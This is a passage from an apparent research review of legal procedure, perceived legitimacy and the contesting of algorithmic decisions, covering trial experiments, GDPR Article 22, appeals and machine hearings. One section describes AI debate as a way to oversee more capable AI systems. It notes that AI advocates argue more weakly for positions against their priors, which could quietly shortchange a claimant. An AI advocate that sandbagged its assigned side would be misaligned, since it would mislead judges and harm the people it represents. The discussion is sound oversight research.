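Defenders of the adversarial system had long claimed that it also finds the truth, because each side has a reason to look for all the relevant facts. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this with 104 first-year law students, who acted as attorneys in the case of a man who had stabbed a friend during a tavern fight. The students bought facts about the case with points, and each fact cost more than the last. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The experimenters told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also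 set the share of discovered facts that favoured a student's side at 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

Partisans passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client. An index of slant ran from 0, where students passed on the same mix of facts they had found, to 1, the greatest possible slant. Partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the condition, and neutral students averaged between 0.01 and 0.15.

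A judge hears from both sides, however, so Lind and colleagues also worked out what reached the judge from each pair of attorneys:

| Share of the facts found that favoured the client | Two neutral attorneys | A partisan for the client and a neutral attorney | Two opposing partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| **25%** | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |

The two partisans' slants cancelled out when the evidence was balanced, but when it was uneven, the pair made the weaker side look stronger than it was in the evidence they had found. Partisans with a weak case searched harder, buying about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral students in the same position. Partisans with a balanced or strong case searched no harder than anyone else, and the judge received about the same number of different facts under every arrangement. The experiment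 therefore gave little support to the claim that opposing sides uncover more facts.

Lind and colleagues saw a possible advantage in the tilt towards the weaker side. If an investigation happens to turn up unrepresentative evidence, the tilt partly corrects for it. The housing claimant might benefit if the program records only a few facts about her and misses the ones that would help. But if the file is accurate, the tilt makes a correct refusal look more doubtful than it is.

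Diamond and Zeisel point out that each student had only one case. A busy lawyer with many clients might put less work into a hopeless case, not more. Arguing for one side can also change what a person believes. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review of the psychology of American lawyers, argues that an adversarial role skews how lawyers interpret the evidence towards their own side. An official whose job is to defend the program's scores may therefore become less able to notice a wrong score.

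### The pull of earlier cases

The year before, Thibaut, Walker and Lind had published an experiment on decision-makers. College students judged whether a man had used lawful force in self-defence. Half of them first heard a series of similar cases, most of which involved unlawful force. All the students then heard 50 short statements about the new case, 25 suggesting the force was lawful and 25 suggesting it was unlawful. Some students heard one person read all 50, while others heard a "prosecution" and a "defense" speaker read 25 each.

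For students who had not heard the earlier cases, the number of speakers did not significantly affect the verdict. Students who had heard them gave guilty verdicts more often when one person presented everything. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners discount what they hear from speakers they expect to be partisan, but are less critical of someone who seems balanced.

Some programs assess claimants by comparing them with past cases. A caseworker who has just confirmed 20 of a program's refusals may also expect the next one to be right. Hearing someone argue for the claimant might help the caseworker judge that claimant by her own circumstances.

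It is less clear that this would make the decision more accurate. The legal scholar Damaska objected in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975) that the students were given the facts and only had to apply a legal standard to them, which is more like hearing closing arguments than weighing evidence. The case also had no known correct verdict, so the students who followed the earlier cases may have been right. Damaska adds that reducing false convictions is different from reducing errors overall. Similarly, a hearing that prevents some wrongful refusals of housing benefit could lead to a larger number of wrongful payments. A city might reasonably accept that, even though it would make more errors overall.

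Damaska thought that theory alone could not settle whether inquisitorial or adversarial procedure finds the truth more often. An inquisitorial judge has to read the file to ask sensible questions, and may form a theory of the case too early. In an adversarial trial the judge can keep an open mind for longer, but lawyers' preparation can alter what witnesses remember, and cross-examination can make a reliable witness look unreliable.

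### How the accused reacted

Several early experiments asked the people on trial what they thought. In one that Diamond and Zeisel describe, participants were accused of business espionage. Some believed they were guilty, some innocent, and others did not know. Both the accused and the onlookers favoured the adversarial trial.

*Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980) reports an experiment in which 111 male undergraduates were led to believe they were charged with wrongdoing that they knew they had not committed. After an adversarial or a nonadversarial trial, the students heard a verdict of innocent or guilty. They considered the adversarial trial fairer, and its verdicts fairer and more satisfying. This evidence is unusually relevant because the students believed that they themselves faced a real charge.

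The students also rated verdicts as more accurate and less biased after an adversarial trial. They may have liked the procedure because they thought it was accurate, or their liking for it may have raised their ratings. Innocent students who were convicted knew the verdict was wrong whichever procedure produced it. If the difference held among them, it would suggest that liking a procedure can raise people's ratings of accuracy along with their other ratings. A mediation analysis of such ratings could then credit perceived accuracy with an effect that came from fairness.

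Another experiment in Thibaut and Walker's book separated three features of an adversarial trial: having two attorneys instead of one, having each attorney take a client's side, and letting clients choose their attorneys. Diamond and Zeisel report that each feature raised satisfaction equally among participants whose case was being tried. Among onlookers, only the second attorney made a difference. An onlooker may be satisfied to see both sides represented, while a claimant also cares whether her advocate is on her side and whether she chose that advocate. Asking onlookers about adversarial review could therefore miss much of what matters to claimants.

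In another of the experiments, whether the judge was active or passive did not affect how just people thought an adversarial trial was. A claimant who keeps her advocate might therefore find the process nearly as fair when the referee asks her questions.

Diamond and Zeisel object mainly that the experiments compared exaggerated versions of the adversarial and inquisitorial systems. In real European courts, lawyers oppose each other, suggest evidence and can ask questions once the judge has finished. An experiment in which the judge controls everything therefore makes the adversarial system look better than it would beside a real inquisitorial court. Diamond and Zeisel also doubt that college students could stand in for the general public.

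### Later tests of the theory

In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) ran two studies to test whether the public associates the inquisitorial system with truth and the adversarial system with justice, which Thibaut and Walker had not tested. In the first study, which covered civil and criminal disputes, people thought the adversarial system produced less truth but more justice than the inquisitorial system, as the theory predicts.

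In the second study, litigants' ratings of the truth and justice an adversarial system produced depended heavily on whether they had won or lost, while their ratings of the inquisitorial system did not. This weakens the hope that adversarial review will reconcile people to losing, because losers seem to think less of it than winners do. One possible reason is that people who lose an adversarial case can blame the skill of the other side's lawyer, but have less of an excuse when a neutral investigator handled the case. This result does not fit easily with the one from 1980, when the innocent students thought better of verdicts after an adversarial trial.

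Sevier's 2020 article reports three further experiments with Americans recruited online. In one, 198 people read about a woman suing a drug company over an antibiotic that she said had made her violently ill. In the adversarial version, each side called and cross-examined witnesses. In the inquisitorial version, the judge did nearly all the questioning. Average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 were:

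| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 4.62 | 5.13 |
| **Justice** | 5.08 | 3.67 |
| **Legitimacy** | 4.97 | 4.98 |

People thought that the adversarial court was less likely to find the truth, yet they considered it just as legitimate. Something other than perceived accuracy must have made up the difference, and the obvious candidate is fairness. Sevier's mediation analysis traces two main routes by which moving from the adversarial to the inquisitorial version could affect legitimacy:

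through accuracy: 1.63 × 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.37

through fairness: −1.90 × 0.54 × 0.48 = −0.49

In the accuracy route, people found the witnesses 1.63 points more credible under the inquisitorial procedure. Each point of credibility was associated with 0.56 more points of perceived accuracy, and each point of accuracy with 0.40 more points of legitimacy. In the fairness route, people thought the inquisitorial procedure gave the parties 1.90 points less control, respect and ability to persuade the judge, which was associated with less perceived justice and therefore less legitimacy. With the smaller routes included, the inquisitorial procedure's total effect on legitimacy was about zero.

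The later steps in each route are correlations, and they may arise because people who like courts rate everything highly. The averages in the table don't depend on those steps, so they are the stronger evidence that accuracy isn't all that matters. But they are imprecise, because each version had only roughly 100 people, and the true difference in legitimacy could be as large as 0.4 points in either direction. The participants were also onlookers, and the inquisitorial version let the parties ask only minor questions, much like the exaggerated versions that Diamond and Zeisel criticised.

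Sevier's other two experiments used the case of a driver who had hit a child on a rainy night. The dispute was either about whether the defendant had been the driver or about whether an admitted driver had been careful enough. In the first of these experiments, 300 people rated truth as more important in identifying the driver than in judging the driver's care (5.10 against 4.51). This counts against Thibaut and Walker's view that all legal disputes are mainly about justice. But people rated justice as about as important as truth in identifying the driver (5.12), so Sevier overstates the difference in describing such cases as much more concerned with truth.

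In the other driver experiment, 339 people compared the two procedures directly. When the dispute was over whether the driver had been careful enough, 67 per cent chose the adversarial procedure. When it was over who had been driving, 55 per cent chose the inquisitorial one, and people were close to neutral on a scale of how strongly they preferred one procedure to the other. Sevier concludes that matching the procedure to the dispute increases legitimacy, but the experiment measured which procedure people preferred, not whether they thought a decision was rightful. If the preference carries over to benefits, people might be content for an official to establish whether the lodger has left, but want two sides to argue over whether the claimant's rent is reasonable.

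Preferences also depend on what people are used to. Thibaut and Walker found that students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred the adversarial procedure. Anderson and Otto (2003), in *Perceptions of fairness in the justice system*, gave Dutch and American participants short descriptions of how the two systems really work. Participants thought the adversarial system was more likely to let both victim and defendant speak and to bring out all the evidence, but each group clearly preferred its own country's system. The Dutch therefore did not want the adversarial procedure even though they saw its advantages for voice. The belief about evidence is doubtful, since the judge in the 1973 experiment received no more facts from partisans. Few people have grown up with any procedure for reviewing AI decisions, so early reactions to one may change as it becomes familiar.

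### Whether courts gain more from truth or from fair treatment

Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy*, used a nationally representative survey of Americans to compare two explanations of why people regard courts as legitimate. The first is that courts gain legitimacy by finding the truth and punishing justly, and fair procedures matter because they help achieve those goals. The second is that fair procedures contribute to legitimacy directly, as the relational account holds.

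Both explanations had some support. People who thought courts found the truth saw them as more legitimate, and so did people who thought courts punished justly, though the belief about truth mattered more. But the strongest effect of procedural justice on legitimacy was direct rather than through beliefs about verdicts or sentences. A survey like this cannot show which belief causes which.

The direct effect came mostly from how people thought judges treated the public, including whether the judges seemed trustworthy and concerned. Voice and neutrality in reaching decisions mattered less. Adding an opposing side mainly gives people more voice and more control over the evidence. If the survey is a good guide, having an advocate is a less important part of fair treatment than having a referee who shows concern for the claimant.

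Real defendants do not necessarily separate accuracy from fairness as neatly as these models do. For *Speaking of Justice*, Ansems, van den Bos and Mak interviewed 100 defendants in Dutch criminal cases and let them raise their own concerns. Most brought up the fairness of the procedure, and their idea of it included accuracy, neutrality, voice, the information behind the decision, how people treated them and whether the court considered their case properly.

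### How a debate between AI systems works

Computer scientists proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The hope is that a judge who could not spot a false claim alone will recognise it once an equally capable opponent has attacked it. A typical debate goes like this:

1. The organiser chooses a question with two possible answers, such as whether the office should have counted the lodger's income.
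2. The organiser assigns one answer to each of two AI systems, often copies of the same model.
3. Each system writes an opening argument without seeing the other's.
4. Each system reads the other's argument and responds, for a fixed number of rounds.
5. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and chooses an answer.

The purpose is accuracy, which is almost the reverse of Thibaut and Walker's view that opposing sides serve justice at some cost to truth.

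In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. They collected 507 human judgements across five experiments. People chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one assigned answer instead, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

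Despite this improvement, individual judges were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time if they had guessed. People did better in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), reaching 70.1 per cent accuracy on disputed claims about COVID-19. AI judges imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent. But replacing the human judge with an AI model doesn't reliably help. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance.

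*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) identifies conditions under which debate helps an AI judge. In this form of debate, one system proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by making the judge less likely to endorse wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge checked the criticism instead of only summarising it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

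Elasky and colleagues also found that removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because the critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit. An office interested only in accuracy could therefore save money by having one system criticise each refusal and skipping the replies, though a claimant might object to having no chance to answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a less adversarial method, in which the AI systems work together to find the exact point on which they disagree so that the judge can check it. This method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average, which suggests that the most accurate form of AI review may not closely resemble a trial.

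### An advocate the claimant did not choose

In an ordinary AI debate about the housing claim, the office or its supplier would choose both systems, write their instructions and decide which documents they receive. One system would argue for the claimant, but she would have no process control because she could not choose it, brief it or stop it from making a bad argument. Participants in Thibaut and Walker's experiment were more satisfied when there were two attorneys, when one was on their side and when they had chosen their own. The claimant would have two advocates, perhaps including one on her side, but not one she had chosen. Onlookers in the experiment cared only that there were two attorneys, so onlookers to an AI debate might find it more convincing than the claimant does.

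The claimant would also have reason to worry about the quality of her advocate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI systems argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs. If both advocates are copies of a model that tends to agree with the refusal, the one assigned to her may make the weaker case. Both advocates may also overlook the same things. If neither realises that a form lists a lodger who has moved out, the judge will never hear about it, though the claimant would have mentioned it at once.

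An office could restore some of a claimant's process control by letting her brief her advocate, correct the advocate's mistakes before the judge reads them, or bring her own AI system. However, claimants who write well or can afford a better system might gain an advantage.

There appears to be no published study of whether affected people accept decisions that a judge reaches through AI debate. Experiments on debate instead measure whether the judge is right. The nearest evidence is in *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), which describes an AI interviewer that asks people about their experiences of policy issues and a display that shows those experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, using the display increased perceived legitimacy and trust, even though every participant faced a decision that went against their stated preference.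 But the decisions were about public policy and no AI systems argued against each other, so the result does not show that debate would have the same effect.

A direct test would need people with something to lose, such as applicants for a small hardship grant. After a program refused them, the researchers would randomly assign each applicant to one of four reviews:

| | Applicant takes no part | Applicant takes part |
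|---|---|---|
| **One AI reviewer** | It reads the file | It also reads her statement |
| **AI debate** | Two systems argue from the file | She briefs and corrects the system on her side |

A human judge would make the final decision in all four versions. The main comparison should cover applicants whom the rules clearly exclude, because their refusals should stand under every version. If it included other applicants, each procedure would overturn different refusals, and the groups still refused would no longer be comparable. The researchers would also tell applicants how often the procedure had been wrong in earlier tests. They could use two models, one more accurate than the other, so that applicants saw different but true error rates.

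Applicants would then rate whether the refusal was rightful, whether they accepted it and how likely the final decision was to be correct. The researchers could also offer everyone a free second review by a person and treat taking it as a sign of non-acceptance. The referendum in the Gothenburg experiment raised acceptance by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a difference that large between two versions would take about 150 refused applicants in each.

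If people value debate only for its accuracy, most of its advantage should disappear among applicants who know that it makes as many errors as a single reviewer. If they value control, debate should do little for applicants who take no part in it, and a single reviewer who reads their statements might do nearly as well as a debate they can influence. Showing the same cases to onlookers would test whether seeing two sides is again enough to satisfy them.

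## Appeals and hearings

An appeal is a request to review a decision and change it if it is wrong. It needs no opposing side, so it usually takes fewer resources than a debate. European law requires something like it for many automated decisions. Experiments on appeals have given very different results. In one set of surveys, an appeal raised the perceived legitimacy of unwelcome AI decisions more than an audit or a human overseer did. In an experiment on social media, several kinds of appeal did not improve perceived fairness.

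### From notice to remedy

An appeal begins with notice. Citron explains in *Technological Due Process* that due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires government agencies to give people notice and an opportunity to be heard. The housing claimant needs to know that the office has refused her, that a program scored her claim, and how and by when she can object. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law for ideas about challenging AI decisions, describes a survey by Myers West of social media users. The 230 users who had appealed the removal of their posts reported difficulties, such as being told they could appeal but not how. Another 245 did not appeal, some because they did not know how and others because they did not expect a reply.

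The claimant then has to say what was wrong. She might object to a fact (the lodger has moved out), to how the program applied a rule to that fact, to the rule itself (a lodger's income shouldn't count), or to the office using a program. According to an article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, it is often unclear which of these things people can contest. If the program did exactly what its designers intended, a reviewer may find no error even though the claimant has a real grievance. Citron's analysis suggests that automation makes this problem worse. Agencies traditionally made general rules in public, where anyone could comment, and applied them to individuals separately. Automated systems combine the two steps, so the claimant can lose because of a rule she never had a chance to oppose.

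The reviewer of an appeal could be the caseworker who sent the decision, a senior colleague, a separate board within the city, or an outside body such as the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions about posts. It could also be a second program. These reviewers differ in their independence and in their power to overrule the first decision, so two procedures called appeals can have little in common.

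An appeal can give the claimant a voice at two points. She states her case in writing when she sets out her grounds, and she may state it again at a hearing, where she can correct a reviewer who has misunderstood her. If the reviewer reads only the original file, she has no voice. She speaks only after the program's decision, but the students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's study valued having a say even when it came too late to change anything, and the claimant can still win.

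Finally, the reviewer gives reasons and, if the appeal succeeds, a remedy. The reasons show the claimant whether anyone considered what she said. The remedy could be paying her or rerunning the program with the correct income. Neither remedy would help the next claimant whose lodger has left if the form still has no place to report that.

Many people never reach an appeal. *Contestability on the Margins*, from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, describes a study that asked marginalised applicants for public services in the United States and India about the whole process, from applying to appealing. They needed an explanation of a refusal before they could contest it, but an explanation wasn't enough, because some were afraid to contest the decision and some lacked the legal knowledge. The study also questions whether a human reviewer is enough to make a process accountable.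 Experiments that only tell people they can appeal leave out these obstacles, so they probably overstate what a right of appeal does for the people who find it hardest to use.

### What Article 22(3) guarantees

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, covers decisions that a machine makes with no human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if a law authorises it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) obliges the organisation to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. At a minimum, the person must be able to:

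- obtain human intervention from the organisation
- express a point of view
- contest the decision

The second of these is a right to voice and the third is close to a right of appeal. But the paragraph does not specify how independent the reviewer must be, whether the person gets a hearing, or what happens if the organisation was wrong. Guidance on the regulation suggests an internal review after the decision, according to Pursuit. A bank could therefore comply by having one of its own employees read a customer's complaint.

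The housing claimant might not have even these rights. If a law authorises the office to automate its decisions, Article 22(3) does not apply directly, and that law must itself provide suitable safeguards. If a caseworker actually decides each claim and weighs the program's score with other factors, Article 22 does not apply at all.

### Nine surveys about companies' decisions

The largest study of appeals against algorithmic decisions, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), compares appeals with other procedures. It reports nine vignette surveys in the United States, each with 384 to 538 respondents from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short vignettes about a company's decision and moved a slider to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate." The slider ran from −100 to +100,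 but respondents could not see the numbers.

The vignettes covered five kinds of decision: which adverts a person sees, which songs an app suggests, whether a platform takes down a video, whom a company hires, and which claims an insurer pays. Some surveys also stated the outcome. Some mentioned an extra factor that the program had used, which was the person's online activity, the day of the week, or the person's race and ethnicity. And some described one of five procedures:

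- Notice: the company tells people that a program made the decision.
- Appeal: people can appeal to a review board.
- Human oversight: the company has hired a professional to oversee the automated decision.
- Audit: an outside firm checks every year that the decisions are not biased.
- Impact assessment: the company has studied the effects of the system.

In one vignette, for example, a program might turn down an applicant for a job at a grocery store, and the applicant might learn that a review board hears appeals. Average ratings with and without an appeal were:

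| | No procedure mentioned | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | 33.23 | 35.83 |
| **Bad outcome** | −4.07 | 17.89 |
| **Program partly used the day of the week** | −21.87 | −13.12 |
| **Program partly used race** | −34.09 | −31.94 |

The appeal hardly changed ratings of good outcomes, but it raised ratings of bad outcomes by 22 points. People still rated bad outcomes well below good ones, though the gap shrank from 37 points to 18. When the program had used race, the appeal made no significant difference. People seem to have thought such decisions were wrong in a way that an appeal could not fix.

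### How much of the 22 points comes from the appeal

The averages with and without an appeal come from separate surveys, which Martin and Waldman ran over four months with different respondents. The vignettes in the survey without an appeal did not include any procedure. Some of the 22-point difference could therefore come from differences between the respondents, or from mentioning a procedure of any kind.

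Comparisons within a single survey avoid this problem. Four of the surveys included all five procedures, and Martin and Waldman estimated how many points each added to or took from the rating, compared with mere notice. Asterisks mark the differences that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level:

| What else the vignettes stated | Appeal | Audit | Human oversight | Impact assessment |
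|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 4.54* | −3.01* | −6.49* | −6.58* |
| **Outcome** | 8.33* | 2.96* | −0.44 | −4.61* |
| **Extra factor** | 1.10 | 1.40 | −2.78 | −1.83 |
| **Outcome and extra factor** | 1.65 | 2.15 | 0.28 | −2.02 |

An appeal was the only procedure that produced higher ratings than notice in all four surveys, but the differences were small on a 200-point scale, and only two of the four were significant. An audit lowered ratings when the vignettes gave no outcome and raised them by about the same amount when they did, and both results were significant. Martin and Waldman conclude that only an appeal makes decisions more legitimate, but this doesn't account for the higher ratings with an audit when the outcome was given. A safer conclusion is that the effect of an audit depends on what else people know about the decision.

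The 8.33 is an average over good and bad outcomes, so the effect on bad outcomes alone must be larger. In the survey that combined outcomes with procedures, the overall average was 19.26 and bad outcomes rated 27.43 points below good ones. These published averages imply that bad outcomes rated roughly 2 or 3 under the four procedures without an appeal, compared with 17.89 under an appeal. So within one survey, an appeal raised ratings of bad outcomes by about 15 points, which is still a substantial effect and better evidence than the 22.

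The comparison across surveys is much more misleading for race, because the appeal itself probably contributed very little to the difference in ratings. When vignettes also included the outcome, respondents rated decisions that had used race about 10 points higher with an appeal (−33.17 instead of −43.59 for bad outcomes, and −24.59 instead of −34.18 for good ones). But the overall average was also about 11 points higher in the survey with procedures than in the one without. Within the survey with procedures, an appeal raised ratings by only 1.65 points more than notice did.

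Notice is also a low baseline. When vignettes described only the kind of decision, the average rating was 25.53. Adding a procedure and nothing else lowered it to 18.58. Vignettes with an appeal averaged about 25, so an appeal only brought the rating back to roughly where it was when no procedure was mentioned. Perhaps mentioning an audit or an overseer made respondents wonder what could go wrong.

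### Why the appeal helped only with bad outcomes

Martin and Waldman did not ask how accurate respondents thought the decisions were, so their surveys cannot show whether the appeal worked through perceived accuracy. Their results are consistent with that explanation. Job applicants who get the job don't appeal, so appeals correct wrongful refusals but not mistaken approvals. Someone who cared only about accuracy could reasonably rate refusals higher when an appeal is available and rate approvals the same.

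Respondents may also have rated refusals that could be appealed higher because they were not final, and so were less bad outcomes, regardless of accuracy or fair treatment. If so, the appeal changed outcome favourability as much as it changed the procedure. No vignette described a failed appeal.

Respondents also judged decisions about other people, described as "a policy holder" or "an applicant", and spent perhaps 20 to 30 seconds on each vignette. Reading so many in a row may have drawn their attention to whatever kept changing, such as the procedure. Martin and Waldman describe the appeal as one to a human decision-maker, but the vignettes mentioned only a review board, so the surveys cannot show that respondents valued the reviewer being human.

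The surveys are more conclusive about how the outcome and the importance of a decision affect legitimacy ratings than about the effect of procedure. In the survey that stated only the outcome, ratings were 43.90 points lower when the outcome was bad than when it was good. Respondents also thought it less legitimate for a program to make important decisions. When vignettes described only the decision, hiring and insurance rated 47.20 points below adverts and music. But a bad outcome lowered ratings more when the decision was trivial. Ratings for adverts and music fell from 50.21 to −9.31, while those for hiring and insurance fell from 23.19 to −3.49. Martin and Waldman suggest that people expect a program to get easy decisions right.

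One survey described decisions made by people instead of programs, with the same outcomes and extra factors. Responses averaged −17.11 for human decisions and −20.65 for automated ones. Respondents objected to the use of race or the day of the week almost as strongly when a person made the decision.

### Public decisions

*Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, from the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center, summarises a study by Waldman and Martin of decisions by public authorities. They varied the type of decision, the procedure, the data and the resulting errors, and compared algorithmic decisions with similar human ones. The importance of a decision affected how legitimate people thought it was.

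Human oversight raised perceived legitimacy here, even when the decisions were likely to contain serious errors, whereas in the company surveys it had no effect or a negative one. It helped most with important decisions such as parole, policing and healthcare. People may expect personal responsibility from a public authority making such decisions, but not from a music app. The housing claimant's case is closer to these public decisions, so the ranking of procedures from the company surveys may not apply to her.

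Errors also damaged legitimacy more when people made them than when algorithms made the same ones, which suggests that legitimacy depends on more than perceived accuracy.

### A hearing before a machine

An appeal could end with a hearing before another program, if claimants would accept one. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether people see any point in speaking to a machine that decides their case. Their first experiment had 1,710 participants, matched to the American population on age, gender, race and politics. Each read one story in which a man called John Smith asked for a refund for a camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and was refused.

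The stories varied in three ways. Either a human or an algorithm decided. John either got a hearing or did not, and before the algorithm a hearing meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words, so that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. And the decision was either interpretable, with a flowchart that let anyone see how much each factor had counted, or too complex to describe simply. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment repeated the bail story with 5,086 people. The average effects were:

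| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm instead of a human** | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| **Hearing instead of none** | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| **Interpretable decision instead of an opaque one** | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an interpretable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison is useful where the alternative is an overworked official who reads a file and gives no real reasons. Hearings and clear reasons also made the human judge seem fairer, so when both offer the same procedure, the human judge keeps most of this advantage over the algorithm.

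Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the value of a hearing before a machine and one before a human, but in both of their experiments the hearing before a human added more. In the larger experiment, a hearing added 0.355 points before a human judge and 0.226 before an algorithm, and the gap was wider in the smaller one. Pooling the two experiments gives a difference of about 0.17 points, at the edge of statistical significance. So a hearing before a machine probably has some value to people, and quite possibly less than a hearing before a person.

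The type of case affected ratings more than anything about the judge did. When a human decided, participants rated the sentencing procedure 1.38 points higher than the refund procedure, about three times the difference in ratings between human and algorithm. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may trust public courts more than private arbitration, which decided the refund. Participants may also have sympathised more with a customer who had a smudged lens than with a man whose bank robbery had killed someone. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly reflected whether they thought the person deserved to lose.

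### Accuracy explains the gap better than voice does

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues also used mediation analysis to ask why people thought human judges fairer. Besides rating fairness, participants estimated how often the judge was right. They also rated whether the judge had considered all the facts, whether the judge had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had a good chance to state his case. These beliefs accounted for the following shares of the gap between human and algorithm:

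- accuracy: 29.3 per cent
- thoroughness: 27.3 per cent
- understanding: 12.0 per cent
- voice: 2.0 per cent

People's preference for human judges came more from expecting them to be careful and correct than from expecting them to listen. They expected this even though every story described the judge, human or algorithm, as highly accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore think this preference could disappear, or even reverse, where algorithms demonstrably make fewer mistakes.

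The analysis explains the difference between human and algorithmic judges. It does not explain the difference between having a hearing and having none, so it does not show that hearings matter only because they improve accuracy. Voice could account for a large part of the benefit of a hearing and still explain almost none of the preference for human judges, if people thought John had about the same chance to speak to either.

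The shares are also uncertain. Participants rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so someone who had called the procedure unfair may then have rated the judge as inaccurate to be consistent. The analysis adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but it assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of rating. The questions also differed in that participants gave their own view of accuracy, but for voice they had to guess how John felt.

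John lost in every story, but participants still thought the procedure was fairer when he'd had a hearing. Hope of a reversal can't explain this, because they already knew the result.

### What people want from a reviewer

People who face a decision themselves have another reason to care who reviews it. People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that this is because people want control over the process to improve their chances of a favourable result, and they see a human as easier to influence.

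Their online study supports this account. People who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants also valued interacting with the reviewer because it gave them a chance to influence the result and make sure the reviewer understood them.

Thibaut and Walker held that people value process control for what it can get them. On a view like theirs, a claimant who expects to be persuasive would be right to prefer a human reviewer she can sway, but a claimant who writes badly or speaks little English might do better with a program.

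A preference for human review doesn't show which of its features people want. In an ordinary appeal, a human reviewer is also someone to talk to and often comes from outside the team that made the first decision. A city might be able to provide some of these features without the others. A 2025 conjoint experiment by Lyons and colleagues therefore varied the reviewer, the reviewer's independence, the means of communication, the style of the review and its cost separately. The loan experiment by Yurrita Semperena and colleagues similarly separates the right to contest a decision from human oversight. The conjoint design shows which review people would choose, but not whether they would consider its decisions rightful.

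### Appeals that made no difference

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested appeals against automated content moderation, in which a program decides whether a social media user has broken the platform's rules. In a large online experiment, they compared several appeal designs with no appeal. None of the designs made people see the decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel that they had more control.

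The appeals that participants wrote suggest a reason. Many argued that the decision was wrong, but some also objected to the goal of moderating content, to the use of automation, or to the inconsistency of the system as a whole. A reviewer who can only confirm or reverse one decision can't act on those broader objections. The claimant who thinks that a program should not decide who gets housing benefit is in the same position, because she can say so in an appeal but the reviewer has no power to change it.

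### Reconciling the results

Appeals appear to help when people think a particular decision may be a mistake, and to do little when they object to the basis on which the system decides. That would explain some of the apparent conflict in the results. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, an appeal helped with unexplained refusals but made no significant difference to decisions that had used race. People who objected to automated moderation in general thought no better of it when it had an appeal. This explanation comes from comparing separate studies, and nobody has tested it by giving the same appeal to people with different kinds of complaint.

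The effects are also small. An appeal raised ratings by 8.33 points on Martin and Waldman's 200-point scale when vignettes stated an outcome, and a hearing raised them by 0.287 points on Chen and colleagues' 1-to-7 scale. Both increases are between 4 and 5 per cent of the full range. If ratings vary as much as they did in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, detecting such an effect reliably takes about 600 people for each version of the procedure. An experiment that divides its participants among several designs of appeal can easily miss a small difference.

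The studies also differ on why people want review. Accuracy and thoroughness were prominent in Chen and colleagues' study, while influence was prominent in Lyons and colleagues'. This may be because onlookers and affected people want different things. Chen and colleagues' participants had nothing to gain from John's case, so they had no reason to care whether he could sway the judge. Lyons and colleagues asked about people who face the decision themselves, for whom a persuadable reviewer is an advantage. If this explanation is right, surveys of the general public will overstate how much claimants care about accuracy.

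It is unclear how much of an appeal's benefit remains when the appeal fails. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that some of it does, but John's hearing came before the only decision in his case. A claimant who appeals and loses has been refused twice, and may have waited months for the second refusal. Researchers could test this by telling some people that an appeal is still open, and others that the board has heard it and upheld the refusal. If the benefit disappeared in the second group, it would have come mostly from the hope of winning.

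## A person who checks the algorithm

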